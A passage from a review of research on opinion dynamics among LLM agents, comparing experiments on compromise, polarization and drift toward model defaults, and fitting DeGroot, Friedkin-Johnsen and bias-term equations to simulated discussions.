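In other experiments, agents seem to seek a compromise instead. Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, had 18 agents discuss how much funding an item should receive when another item competed for the money. The agents had no personas, and each began with a scripted opinion for full, partial or no funding. In each of 90 rounds, two randomly chosen agents saw each other's opinions and then gave new ones.

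Cisneros-Velarde kept the procedure the same but varied the item, which was "Thing A" in the neutral version, "affordable housing" in a positive one and "destructive bombs" in a negative one. The table gives average final opinions for Llama 3 agents with no memory of their earlier opinions.

| Item | Starting opinions | Full funding | Partial funding | None or unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing A | One third each | 0.3% | 96.9% | 2.8% |
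| Thing A | Half full, half none | 2.8% | 81.7% | 15.6% |
| Thing A | 16 of 18 full | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Destructive bombs | One third each | 1.1% | 66.1% | 32.8% |
| Destructive bombs | Half full, half none | 2.5% | 35.3% | 62.2% |
| Destructive bombs | 16 of 18 full | 2.2% | 15.0% | 82.8% |

With the neutral item, nearly all agents ended at partial funding, even when 16 of the 18 had wanted full funding, and they often justified it as a fair balance between the two positions. This looks like compromise, but "partial" covers a wide range, so we can't tell from the percentages alone whether agents settled at the midpoint or near an average dominated by the majority. If we count partial funding as half, the average starting opinion in the group with 16 supporters of full funding was about 92% of the money, and a group that settled there would also appear in the table as partial.

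The result is clearer for the bombs. Groups that began almost unanimously in favor of funding them ended up mostly opposed or declining to name an amount. Neither compromise nor majority influence would produce this reversal, so the model's own leaning must have contributed. Cisneros-Velarde attributes it to safety training, because the agents raised ethical objections. But when opinions started evenly divided, about two thirds of the agents still gave the bombs some funding at the end. Cisneros-Velarde explains this as a conflict between the ethical objections and the tendency to compromise with the other agent. The results also varied widely between runs.

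The opposite extreme, allocating nothing, survived for a different reason. Agents with this position tended to keep it when they met an agent that wanted some funding, saying for instance that the matter needed further discussion. Mistral agents were mostly counted as allocating nothing even for the neutral Thing A (91% after an even start), many because they would not state an amount, so it would be misleading to describe such a group as opposed to funding.

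The answer format also changed the outcome. When agents had to choose full, partial or no funding from a list, most groups settled on partial funding, and no group discussing a negative item ended with agents against funding it. The ethical objections affected the result only when agents could write freely.

According to Cisneros-Velarde, two agents who already agreed kept their position, even on funding for bombs. This conflicts with the same-party debates, in which agents drifted despite agreeing. The funding agents had no personas, and each update followed one brief exchange, so the model's default may have had less opportunity to show. It would help to know how much each model allocates without a scripted opinion or a partner.

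### Agreement without a known end point

A large set of debates shows that agents become more similar to each other, but it doesn't show what they converge on. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), pairs of agents running on Llama-3.2-3B debated 362 topics from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. One agent played an analyst who cared about evidence, the other played an ethicist who cared about values, and a neutral moderator supervised them.

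The agents' final stances had an average similarity of 0.880 after three rounds of debate and 0.892 after seven, where 1 means identical in meaning. Reza interprets this as a natural tendency to seek consensus. But the scores compare the texts, and two people who disagree about airport security still use many of the same words and ideas. Reza's example of polarization, a debate about whether film critics judge films by ideology, ended at 0.770, not far below the average. It is therefore hard to say how much agreement 0.88 represents.

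The setup also cannot show which opinion the agents converge on. The personas assigned a style of reasoning rather than opposing opinions on the topic, so the agents had no opposing positions to compromise between and no majority to follow. In a debate that began from a racist statement about Detroit, the agents moved far from the statement in the first round and ended almost identical to one another, with a similarity score of 0.993. This fits drift toward the model's default, but the score does not show which opinion they reached.

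In a further experiment, Reza told both agents to be contrarian debaters, and they agreed less, with many final scores between 0.3 and 0.7. This instruction asked the agents to be argumentative but did not commit them to a particular unpopular belief. They also ran on a different model, gpt-oss-20B, which may explain part of the difference.

### Agreeing with whatever the statement is

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts are replaced one by one. The question has no scientific answer. In some runs the agents discussed the statement that it is still the same ship, and in others the statement that it is completely different. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from strong disagreement to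 strong agreement.

In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion and a listener declared that it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. The listener's opinion could then move by one step. Opinions were evenly spread at the start of one set of runs, while in another about half the agents started out strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing. In both sets, agents running on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B came to agree with the statement, whichever version they had received.

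Compromise doesn't explain this result, because it would have left the groups near neutral. Majority influence doesn't either, because there was no majority in favor of either version. The agents also had no fixed view of the ship, since they ended up calling it the same in some runs and different in others. Of the two effects distinguished earlier, a pull toward one answer and a lean for or against any claim, this is almost entirely the second. These agents leaned in favor of claims, whereas GPT-3.5 leaned against them.

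A model asked alone might also agree with both a statement and its negation, and its default would then depend on the wording. Brockers and colleagues guard against this by asking agents about both forms of each statement after every round.

Cau and colleagues also ran groups in which all 140 agents disagreed at the start, 101 of them strongly. Mistral agents still moved toward agreement with both wordings, although less firmly when the statement was that the ship is different. Llama agents continued to disagree with both wordings, so the starting majority view persisted whether it was that the ship is the same or that it is different.

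No agent began above mild disagreement, so the Mistral agents could not have passed that point just by moving toward one another. Some must have moved away from arguments they rejected, so part of the "agreement" comes from the rule that turns replies into scores. The prompt is also confusing because its third option is to "IGNORE" one's original opinion, which reads like an invitation to abandon it.

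The preprint attributes the convergence partly to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too much with whoever they are talking to. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), rejects this and argues that agents are more easily persuaded by speakers who favor the statement. The preprint's figures support this for Mistral, whose agents readily accepted arguments for the statement and resisted arguments against it. But Llama agents with evenly spread starting opinions accepted almost any argument, which looks much closer to general agreeableness.

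It is unclear how much the arguments themselves mattered. In the runs that began with two opposed camps, only about 22% of the persuasive messages from Mistral agents were unique. The same few lines repeatedly changed agents' opinions when those lines favored the statement.

### When the favored view belongs to a minority

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, tested whether this lean can overcome a majority. They placed 100 agents in networks and gave 50, 30 or 10 of them the view that the ship is the same. The others strongly disagreed. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled which agents were linked. At 0, agents were linked only to the opposite camp, at 0.5 the camps mixed freely, and at 1 agents were linked only to their own camp.

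Llama 3.2 3B agents drifted toward agreement in evenly split networks unless the camps were fully separated. Even when only 10 agents agreed at the start, "agree" became the most common opinion at setting 0. With more mixing within camps, the 90/10 networks stayed mostly on the side of disagreement. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly changed their opinions in any network, so a 90/10 split stayed close to 90/10.

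The ten-agent minority could have succeeded without any lean toward the statement. At setting 0, each of the 90 disagreeing agents had links only to agents who agreed, so yielding to their neighbors could have produced the same shift. The evenly split networks are better evidence of a lean, since both camps faced equal opposition and the groups still moved toward agreeing with the statement.

The researchers then told each listener how opinions were distributed among its neighbors. Gemma agents, which had ignored the arguments, now changed their opinions. In the 90/10 networks, the minority view spread only at setting 0, where the neighbors of every disagreeing agent supported it, which looks like conformity. Llama agents given the same information moved toward agreement in the 90/10 networks at every setting up to 0.75. Following the local majority would not explain the movement at 0.75,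 where most of a disagreeing agent's links would go to its own side.

The informed Llama networks with 30 supporters remained divided at settings 0.5 and 0.75, although they had started with more supporters than the 90/10 networks. Each setting used only one network, so its particular connections may have affected the result. The paper also tested only the statement that the ship is the same, so its results can't distinguish a tendency to agree with the statement from a belief about the ship.

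The design does not repeat the same-party test either, because its rule prevents two agents with identical opinions from changing them. If the two camps had been completely separated, no agent should have changed its opinion, yet Llama agents gradually moved away from both extremes. Either a few links between the camps remained or the program did not follow the stated rule.

### Groups that split

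Piao and colleagues simulated larger networks, in which agents became divided instead of reaching agreement. They had 1,000 agents, run mainly on OpenAI's models, discuss party allegiance, gun control and abortion. The agents' opinions started in a bell curve around neutral, and each agent could choose to talk to an existing contact or someone new. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. The others formed a left-leaning camp and a smaller right-leaning one.

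Neither compromise nor a uniform pull toward the model default would split a group in this way. One likely reason for the split is that agents chose their partners. By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of interactions took place within a camp, whereas the partisans in Taubenfeld and colleagues' cross-party debates had to listen to each other. But contact with like-minded agents cannot fully explain the split, because partisans became more moderate in the same-party debates.

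The camps were unequal in size. When Piao and colleagues had agents check their messages and opinions for consistency with their current position, the camps became roughly equal, but the groups still split. They conclude that the model's bias caused the imbalance and that interaction caused the division.

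## Equations fitted to the conversations

A group's starting and final opinions don't show how much each influence contributed to the change. To estimate this, researchers fit an equation that splits each change of opinion into parts, such as a pull from neighbors and a pull toward one fixed opinion. They choose the equation's weights to minimize the squared error when predicting the opinions at each step from those at the step before. An equation with enough adjustable weights can fit almost any set of conversations, so the better studies test it on held-out runs, which they did not use to choose the weights.

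### Averaging, loyalty and bias

Most of this work relies on three equations. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) covers the first two, which belong to a family of models that researchers proposed between the 1950s and the 1990s to describe people. All three equations treat an opinion as a number. Suppose it runs from −1 (firmly against a true claim) to +1 (firmly for it), so that a contrarian agent starts at −1.

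The simplest equation is averaging, or the DeGroot model, after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published its general form in 1974:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i at step t, wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j, and Σⱼ sums over all agents, including i. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights sum to 1. A weight of zero means i never hears j, so the weights also describe the network. If opinions can travel from any agent to any other, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, the group ends in full agreement. The shared opinion is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by each agent's influence.

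Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added loyalty to the starting opinion in 1990:

xᵢ(t+1) = a Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + s xᵢ(0)

Here xᵢ(0) is the agent's starting opinion, s is the weight on that opinion, and a is the weight on everyone's current opinions, with a + s = 1. An agent with s = 0 only averages the current opinions, and one with s = 1 never changes its opinion. Because the starting opinion keeps the same weight at every step, agents that start with different opinions usually don't reach full agreement.

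The third equation adds a bias term:

xᵢ(t+1) = a Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + s xᵢ(0) + k b

The bias, b, is a fixed opinion, the same for every agent, and k is its weight. The weights a, s and k sum to 1. If the bias is the model default, the term k b describes a model that keeps returning to that default regardless of what the prompt assigned or what the neighbors write.

The table applies each equation to ten agents who all hear one another equally. The Friedkin-Johnsen row uses s = 0.5. The last row uses k = 0.2 and b = +0.6, with no loyalty to the starting opinion.

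| Equation | Three agents start at −1, seven at +1 | All ten start at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | All end at +0.4 | All stay at −1 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | The three end at −0.3, the seven at +0.7 | All stay at −1 |
| With a bias term | All end at +0.6 | All end at +0.6 |

A contrarian minority therefore disappears under averaging, but survives in a weaker form under Friedkin-Johnsen if its loyalty is strong enough. With s = 0.2, the three contrarians would end at +0.12, slightly on the accepted side. With a bias term and no loyalty, their final position depends only on the bias. If b were −0.6, all ten agents would end up contrarian, including the seven who began by accepting the claim.

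The clearest test is a group whose members all start with the same opinion. Averaging can only produce opinions between the lowest and highest in the group. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) shows that the same limit applies to the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, where final opinions are weighted averages of the starting ones. If the starting opinions are identical, neither equation lets them change, whatever the weights or the network. Yet Chuang and colleagues' ten believers in the global warming hoax moved from +2 to −1.3 on the five-point scale.

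### Right about the speed, wrong about the destination

Yazici and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested averaging on groups of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents exchanged messages for 80 rounds about one of eight subjects, including Bitcoin, euthanasia, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Each agent's starting position was randomly for, against or neutral. The prompts told "self-confident" agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" ones to give it 60%, and to divide the rest equally among their neighbors. Because the prompts set the intended weights, the researchers could calculate the predicted end point without fitting anything. A second model, GPT-5 nano, scored the replies.

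The agents came close to agreement. Across 315 runs, the dispersion of their opinions ended at an average of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompts left out the numerical weights, it ended at 0.165.

Averaging failed to predict what the groups would agree on. It predicted the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With only two categories, for and against, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are weaker evidence against averaging than they seem, because random starting opinions usually average out near the middle. The equation must therefore have predicted "neutral" for most groups, and it would have been wrong whenever a group settled on either side.

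Another 150 runs, on Bitcoin and veganism, were a stricter test of averaging because nearly all the agents in each group started on the same side. If agents only averaged their opinions, the group would stay on that side. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin did stay against it, but groups that started mostly in favor could still turn against it. Veganism groups tended toward approval instead. A general tendency to agree or disagree with any topic would have pushed opinions on both subjects in the same direction, so the model seems to have a separate leaning on each.

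The equation did predict how fast agents would agree. Under averaging, disagreement eventually shrinks by a constant factor, λ, each round. This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. It lies between 0 and 1 and is usually smaller in well-connected networks. Disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln λ) rounds, which is 3.1 rounds for λ = 0.8 and 6.6 for λ = 0.9. The halving times Yazici and colleagues measured in 110 runs closely matched this formula.

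The third equation shows how pure averaging can correctly predict how fast agents agree but not where they end up. The bias term is the same for every agent, so it cancels out of the differences between their opinions. It moves the whole group without directly affecting the order or relative spacing of its members. It does speed up agreement somewhat, because it reduces the weight on current opinions, a, and disagreement is multiplied by a × λ each round instead of λ. With λ = 0.9 and a bias weight of k = 0.3, disagreement would halve every 1.5 rounds instead of every 6.6. The measured times were close to those for pure averaging, so the Gemini agents' bias weight was probably small. With k = 0.03, disagreement would still take 5.1 rounds to halve, but after 80 rounds the group would have covered about 91% of the distance from its starting mean to the bias.

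### Fitting the bias term

Probine and colleagues fitted all three equations to the same conversations and compared them. They used three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B) and three topics (climate change, vaccines and gun control). In each run, they placed 30 agents in a random network and assigned them starting opinions from −1 to +1. For each pairing of model and topic, they fitted the equations to 24 runs and tested them on eight others.

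They also tested homophily, the tendency to listen more to people who agree with you, by reducing the weight on a neighbor as the gap between the two opinions grows. Adding homophily or loyalty to the starting opinion barely changed the fit. Adding the bias term reduced the error in the predicted mean by up to 88%.

The weights in the table come from the fullest equation, which includes homophily and divides the weight on current opinions between the agent's own opinion and the average of its neighbors' opinions. The last column shows how much adding a bias term to the Friedkin-Johnsen model reduces the error. The error is the gap between the predicted and observed mean, added up over each run.

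| Model and topic | Neighbors | Own current opinion | Starting opinion | Bias weight | Bias | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, climate | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.31 | +0.68 | 81% |
| Llama, gun control | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 | +0.85 | 82% |
| Llama, vaccines | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.26 | +0.60 | 88% |
| Qwen, climate | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.20 | +0.54 | 56% |
| Qwen, gun control | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.27 | +0.64 | 66% |
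| Qwen, vaccines | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.22 | +0.49 | 60% |
| Gemma, climate | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.31 | +0.35 | 14% |
| Gemma, gun control | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.17 | +0.40 | 25% |
| Gemma, vaccines | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.37 | +0.57 | 85% |

The weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. This is surprising, because the prompt reminded each agent of its seeded belief before every post and described it as the agent's "stable perspective". The bias weight was between 0.17 and 0.37.

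The neighbors' influence varied more. Neighbors had almost no effect on Llama agents on any topic, but on gun control they influenced Gemma agents about as much as the bias did. Probine and colleagues suggest that newer models may learn in training to respond more to the current conversation, but they acknowledge that three models are too few to establish this.

An equation that includes only the agent's current opinion and the bias, with no term for the other agents, also predicted the group's mean opinion well. For Llama agents discussing climate change, its error was 0.31, compared with 0.29 for the equation that also includes neighbors' opinions and starting opinions, and 1.53 for Friedkin-Johnsen without a bias term. For Qwen agents discussing gun control, it tied for the smallest error of all eight equations tested.

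When the researchers added the bias term to the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, the error in the predicted variance, a measure of how far apart the agents would remain, rose slightly in all nine pairings. A close fit to the mean therefore doesn't show that every contrarian gave in. Some may have held out while others moved further than the equation predicts.

### Thirty deniers, step by step

The fitted weights allow us to calculate what would happen to a group made up entirely of contrarians. Take the Llama agents discussing whether human activities cause climate change, and start all of them at −1. Because they all have the same opinion, the average of any agent's neighbors equals that opinion, so it makes no difference who is linked to whom. The weights on neighbors and on the agent's own opinion simply add up, to 0.0182 + 0.6530 = 0.6712. Writing m(t) for the group's shared opinion, the equation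 becomes:

m(t+1) = 0.6712 m(t) + 0.0203 × (−1) + 0.3086 × 0.6751

The last two terms add up to +0.188 at every step. From −1, the group moves to −0.48, then −0.14, then +0.10, so it crosses to the accepted view during the third step. It settles at 0.188 / (1 − 0.6712), or about +0.57, where another step would change nothing. A group that started unanimously at +1 would settle at about +0.70. The largest possible difference in starting opinions, 2 points, would leave a final difference of 0.12.

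Under both averaging and the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the group would stay at −1 forever. However, this calculation applies the equation to a case unlike the runs it was fitted to, in which agents started with differing opinions.

The GPT-3.5 results on unanimous groups suggest caution in extending it this way. When Chuang and colleagues' agents discussed the claim that global warming is real, a group with balanced opinions ended at +2, while a group that started unanimously at −2 only reached −1.2. To bring all ten agents in the balanced group to +2, the equation needs a bias near +2, very little weight on starting opinions and a strong pull. Those same weights would move the unanimous group well above zero in the same number of exchanges. An equation with constant weights cannot represent agents who adopt the accepted view only after someone voices it.

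### What the bias term may be measuring

Probine and colleagues warn against treating the bias term as a trait of the model. They say that it may combine the model's prior views, the effects of the prompt, habits of wording on each topic and how opinions were scored, and that their experiments do not separate these.

The scoring method is especially open to doubt. It compares the text of each post with a claim and with the same claim preceded by "It is not true that". If posts on a topic tend to resemble the plain statement more than the negated one, whatever their stance, every agent will appear to lean toward the claim. All nine fitted biases are positive, as this error would make them, although real leanings could also produce that result. A positive bias matches the accepted view on climate change, but the largest bias in the table was Llama's on gun control, where there is no accepted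 view.

The timing of the scores could also create apparent drift. Until an agent first posts, the researchers score its prompt, which states the seeded belief directly. Its first post is a different kind of text and may get a milder score even if the agent's belief hasn't changed. When an agent doesn't post in a step, the program carries its last score forward. Suppose that a third of the agents post in each step and that all posts score about +0.6, whatever the agent's stance. The equation would then give a weight of about 0.67 to the agent's own opinion and about 0.33 to a bias of +0.6. These numbers are close to several rows of the table, and they would appear even if no agent was persuaded or returned to a default. This is an extreme case, since the scores correlated moderately with human ratings of 100 climate posts, but part of the fitted bias could arise this way.

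Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, show how far a group's beliefs can move when a language model makes small errors in writing and reading comments. Their 20 agents discuss whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. Each agent's belief is a number from 0 (roads) to 1 (rail), stored outside the model. The model writes a comment to match the speaker's number and, in response to a second prompt, estimates how strongly the comment supports rail. A fixed rule, not the model, then moves the listeners' numbers toward this estimate.

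When the rule made agents very easy to influence, averaging should have brought them to agreement at the starting mean of 0.50. Groups using GPT-5.4 did end there, but those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at 0.15 and those using Llama-4-Scout at 0.01. The Claude groups exaggerated opinions on one side only. For example, a mild preference for roads (0.35) reached listeners as 0.24. Each listener then passed on the exaggerated version, so the error grew with every round. The correlation between the beliefs speakers held and those listeners received was at least 0.94 for every model, so an ordinary accuracy check would have looked reassuring.

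An equation fitted to these groups would include a bias toward roads, even though the researchers invented the town so that no model would have a strong view about it. The errors matter less when agents are stubborn. When Akbar and colleagues had some agents keep giving weight to their starting opinion, all four models ended close to the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions.

In ordinary simulations the agents read one another's words directly, so a faulty score can distort what the researcher records without spreading through the group. Agents could still exaggerate or soften one another's positions when they write and read, and a fitted bias term would include that distortion too.

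### Separating the biases from the interaction

Brockers and colleagues measured opinions from the probabilities of the model's answers, which avoids the problems of text similarity. They also designed their equation to separate several kinds of bias. It predicts the change in agent i's opinion, Δxᵢ, after a round of discussion with agent j, on a scale from −2 to +2:

Δxᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β₁(b − xᵢ) + β₂(2 − xᵢ) + β₃(x₁(0) − xᵢ)

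The first part is interaction, a pull toward the other agent's opinion with strength α. The second is topic bias, a pull toward a fixed opinion b that differs from topic to topic. The third is agreement bias, a pull toward +2, "strongly agree", regardless of the statement. The fourth is anchoring bias, which affects only the second speaker and pulls it toward the first speaker's opening opinion, x₁(0). Each part has a factor that lets it fade over the conversation.

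The researchers could separate topic bias from agreement bias because they used each statement in both a normal and a negated form, much like the two wordings in Chuang and colleagues' experiments. Negating a statement reverses the sign of b but doesn't change the pull toward +2.

They fitted the equation to 25 conversations for each combination of topic and starting opinions, using twelve topics and six models. When the equation included only one of its four parts, topic bias gave the best predictions for all six models. The fitted values of b broadly matched the models' default opinions, which supports the view that agents drift toward those defaults.

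Agreement bias differed greatly between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about as strong as topic bias and interaction. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was negative, so these agents leaned toward disagreeing with any statement. It was close to zero for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Anchoring bias was slightly negative for most models, meaning the second speaker moved away from the first speaker's opening opinion. By itself, anchoring bias predicted changes very poorly.

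Topic bias usually had the largest effect, followed by interaction, but the order tended to reverse for GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the most capable models in the sample. This is weak evidence that more capable models are more influenced by the other agent, because these two also changed their opinions least. Brockers and colleagues note that interaction looks large for them partly because their biases are so small. In the Grok conversations, the two agents ended about as far apart as they began. The six models also differ in their training and in how the researchers ran them, so capability is only one possible explanation.

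These results are evidence against a universal drift toward the default. On average, a contrarian agent running on Grok would keep much of the distance between its view and an opponent's, at least for five rounds. The experiment had only two agents, so it can't show whether the majority in a larger group would change the contrarian's view.

The fading matters for contrarian beliefs too. Most of the movement took place in the first one or two rounds. In an equation with constant weights, any unopposed pull toward the default eventually removes nearly all of the seeded belief. At a strength of 0.3 per round, the belief moves 83% of the distance to the default in five rounds. If the pull starts at 0.3 but halves every round, the belief moves only about half of that distance, however long the conversation lasts. Two simulations with the same first round could therefore leave very different numbers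 of contrarians, and an equation fitted to a short conversation may predict a long one poorly.

To check what b meant, the researchers fine-tuned Mixtral on messages expressing a particular opinion about climate change, and the fitted bias shifted toward that opinion.

### When the older equations are enough

Some conversations fit the older equations without a bias term. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents spend 20 rounds discussing the question "What kind of person is Noah?". Noah is invented, so a model has no facts about him to return to. Averaging described the DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly, with squared errors totalling 0.009 over the whole run. It fitted the Mistral Large agents worst, with a total of 1.10. In separate runs where each agent's first message stayed in the prompt, the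 average Friedkin-Johnsen weight on the starting opinion ranged from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini.

This suggests that the bias term is less important when the model has no opinion to return to, but the test is weak. He and colleagues fitted a separate weight for every pair of agents and reported the errors on the conversations used for the fit. Once a group has settled, any set of averaging weights predicts the next round well, because nothing changes. The researchers also did not fit an equation with a bias term for comparison.

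*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* makes that comparison on held-out runs. Three agents, each hearing from one other agent, spent five rounds diagnosing a disease from a list of symptoms and gave a probability for each candidate. Here the bias term is an "anchor", a fixed set of probabilities that can differ between agents. The evidence for anchors is that in some runs the probability of the correct disease rose above the highest value any agent had given at the start, which cannot happen under averaging or Friedkin-Johnsen. It rose more than 0.10 above that value in 77% of runs for Llama-3.1-70B, 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

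The anchor clearly improved predictions only for Llama. In held-out runs, the equation with an anchor explained 44% of the variation in Llama's changes of opinion, while the older equations each explained about 5%. For Qwen, all three equations explained about a tenth or less. For gpt-oss-20b, adding the anchor made the predictions worse than guessing the average change. Llama groups settled on the correct disease in 43% of runs and groups of the other two models in 57%, so the pull was not reliably toward the truth.

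The agents in this experiment had no seeded beliefs and began with the model's own answers, so their starting opinions were often nearly the same as the model's default. When the two are that close, a pull toward the starting opinion looks just like a pull toward the default. The fitted anchors for Qwen and gpt-oss-20b were close to the agents' first answers. A researcher can tell the two equations apart only when the seeded belief is far from the default, as a contrarian belief usually is.

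Friedkin-Johnsen also fit best in all five runs that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues analyzed for GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, so the small open models may not be typical.

### Does the network matter?

If the bias determines where a group ends up, the pattern of links between agents should have little effect on the result. Probine and colleagues tested this by fitting a separate weight for every link in a fixed network, instead of one weight for all neighbors. The extra weights improved the fit to the training runs, as extra weights almost always do, but made little difference on held-out runs. The error in the mean fell from 0.207 to 0.192 for Gemma agents discussing vaccines, and rose from 0.249 to 0.310 for Llama agents discussing climate change.

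Dhayalkar ran a much larger test, with 73,080 controlled exchanges covering 45 claims and four styles of message. The simulations used a lookup table of how the eight small models reacted to a peer, instead of the models themselves, and ran 10,000 agents for 30 rounds in 27 different networks. For each of the eight models, the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the group's final mean belief.

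Groups of twelve real agents gave similar results. The four layouts were a ring, a star, a network linking every agent to every other, and a "small world" of mostly local links. On a scale from 0 to 1, average final belief in false claims differed by at most 0.11 between layouts for the same model, and by up to 0.82 between models.

Averaging predicts much the same connectivity finding that Dhayalkar presents as a breakdown of the classical theory. Under averaging, connectivity controls how quickly a group agrees, as it did for the Gemini agents. If every agent has equal influence, the group agrees on its starting mean in any connected network. The small effect of the starting mean is stronger evidence against averaging, which predicts that a group that starts 0.1 higher will end 0.1 higher. In the simulations, that difference practically vanished for the two smallest Qwen models and for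 Llama-3.1-8B, and shrank to between 0.02 and 0.05 for four others.

In single exchanges where the two opinions were at least 0.30 apart, between 5% and 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer's opinion. No averaging equation can represent these updates, because they would require a negative weight. Message style also affected beliefs. In the same networks and from the same starting beliefs, simulated groups running on Qwen2.5-7B ended at a mean belief of 0.76 when peers stated their views neutrally and 0.48 when they stated them assertively.

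A stubborn minority had less influence than an averaging model predicts. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the simulated agents at a belief of 0.95. If the other 90% started at an average of 0.5 and each moved halfway toward a random contact's belief every round, the mean of the whole population would be about 0.86 after 30 rounds. In the simulations, adding the stubborn agents moved the final mean by at most 0.15. They mainly prevented agreement, and the share of Llama-3.1-8B runs that reached it fell from 100% to zero. The stubborn agents favored the true view, so the test is only indirect evidence of how a few immovable contrarians would fare.

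*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports a case in which the network did matter. In populations of 1,000 to 100,000 Llama agents choosing between two words, some pairs of words never led to agreement when every agent could meet every other. With one such pair, "young" and "old", agents could agree in two kinds of network, those in which agents had the most similar numbers of contacts. No run reached agreement when the researchers kept each agent's number of contacts but kept changing who the contacts were, so agreement required lasting neighborhoods. This result is compatible with Dhayalkar's finding about connectivity, because it concerns whether a group agrees at all, while Dhayalkar's concerns the group's average belief.

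## Separating the influence of peers from the model's own leanings

A fitted equation divides each change of opinion between the influence of neighbors and the model's own bias, but the division depends on which equation is used. A more direct method is to run the same agents again without neighbors.

An agent can change its opinion during a conversation for reasons unrelated to the other agents. Models reply partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the second time. Being asked again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. The agent also rereads its own earlier answers, so a slightly softer answer can lead to a still softer one. Finally, the model may return to its default view as the persona's influence weakens.

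A no-discussion control keeps all these causes but removes the peers. Suppose an agent starts at −0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1 and ends a 20-round discussion at −0.1. If the same agent answers 20 times alone and ends at −0.2, 0.4 of its 0.5 points of movement would have happened without the discussion. If it stays at −0.6 when alone, all of the movement depends on the discussion.

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* applies this method to 25 agents discussing four contested topics for ten rounds, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each group run had a matching solo run that started from the same first-round statements. In later rounds, each solo agent read only its own previous text. The variance in the solo agents' opinions still fell by 44% on average. The groups ended with less variance than the matching solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, and in 53 runs every agent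 that still held a stance ended on the same side. Discussion therefore reduced disagreement, but without the solo runs, the whole reduction would have looked like an effect of discussion.

The subtraction can also mislead. If agents come to agree almost completely by themselves, peers have little disagreement left to remove, so a small difference between the two runs doesn't prove that peers have little influence.

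### Six models and one policy question

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran the control on commercial models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In each group, ten agents using the same model exchanged statements about electric-car subsidies for 20 rounds. After every round, they answered the six-item survey, scored from −1 (against subsidies) to +1 (for them). Each agent's prompt included its own recent scores. The control kept the personas, the survey and the recent scores in the prompt, but its agents neither wrote nor read statements.

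The researchers used two sets of personas. The committed set had five strong supporters and five strong opponents, such as a climate scientist who considers rapid subsidies "a moral necessity" and the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes large public spending on principle. The mixed set had milder descriptions, such as the skeptical rural mechanic, and its starting opinions were evenly spaced from −0.8 to +0.8.

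The researchers tested the committed personas on five of the models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without peers, every agent finished on the side it started on. The table shows the effect of discussion, where movement is the average distance between an agent's first and last scores.

| Model | Agents still on their side after discussion | Movement in discussion | Movement alone | Final dispersion in discussion | Final dispersion alone |
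|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini agents kept two separate camps throughout, and the GPT-4.1 supporters became more extreme, moving from +0.67 to +0.91. Claude Opus 5 agents largely gave up their positions. Of these agents, 60% kept their side, but that figure alone suggests more conversion than occurred, because only 20% crossed to the other side. The remaining 20% probably ended at exactly zero, since an agent counts as keeping its side only if its score keeps the same sign.

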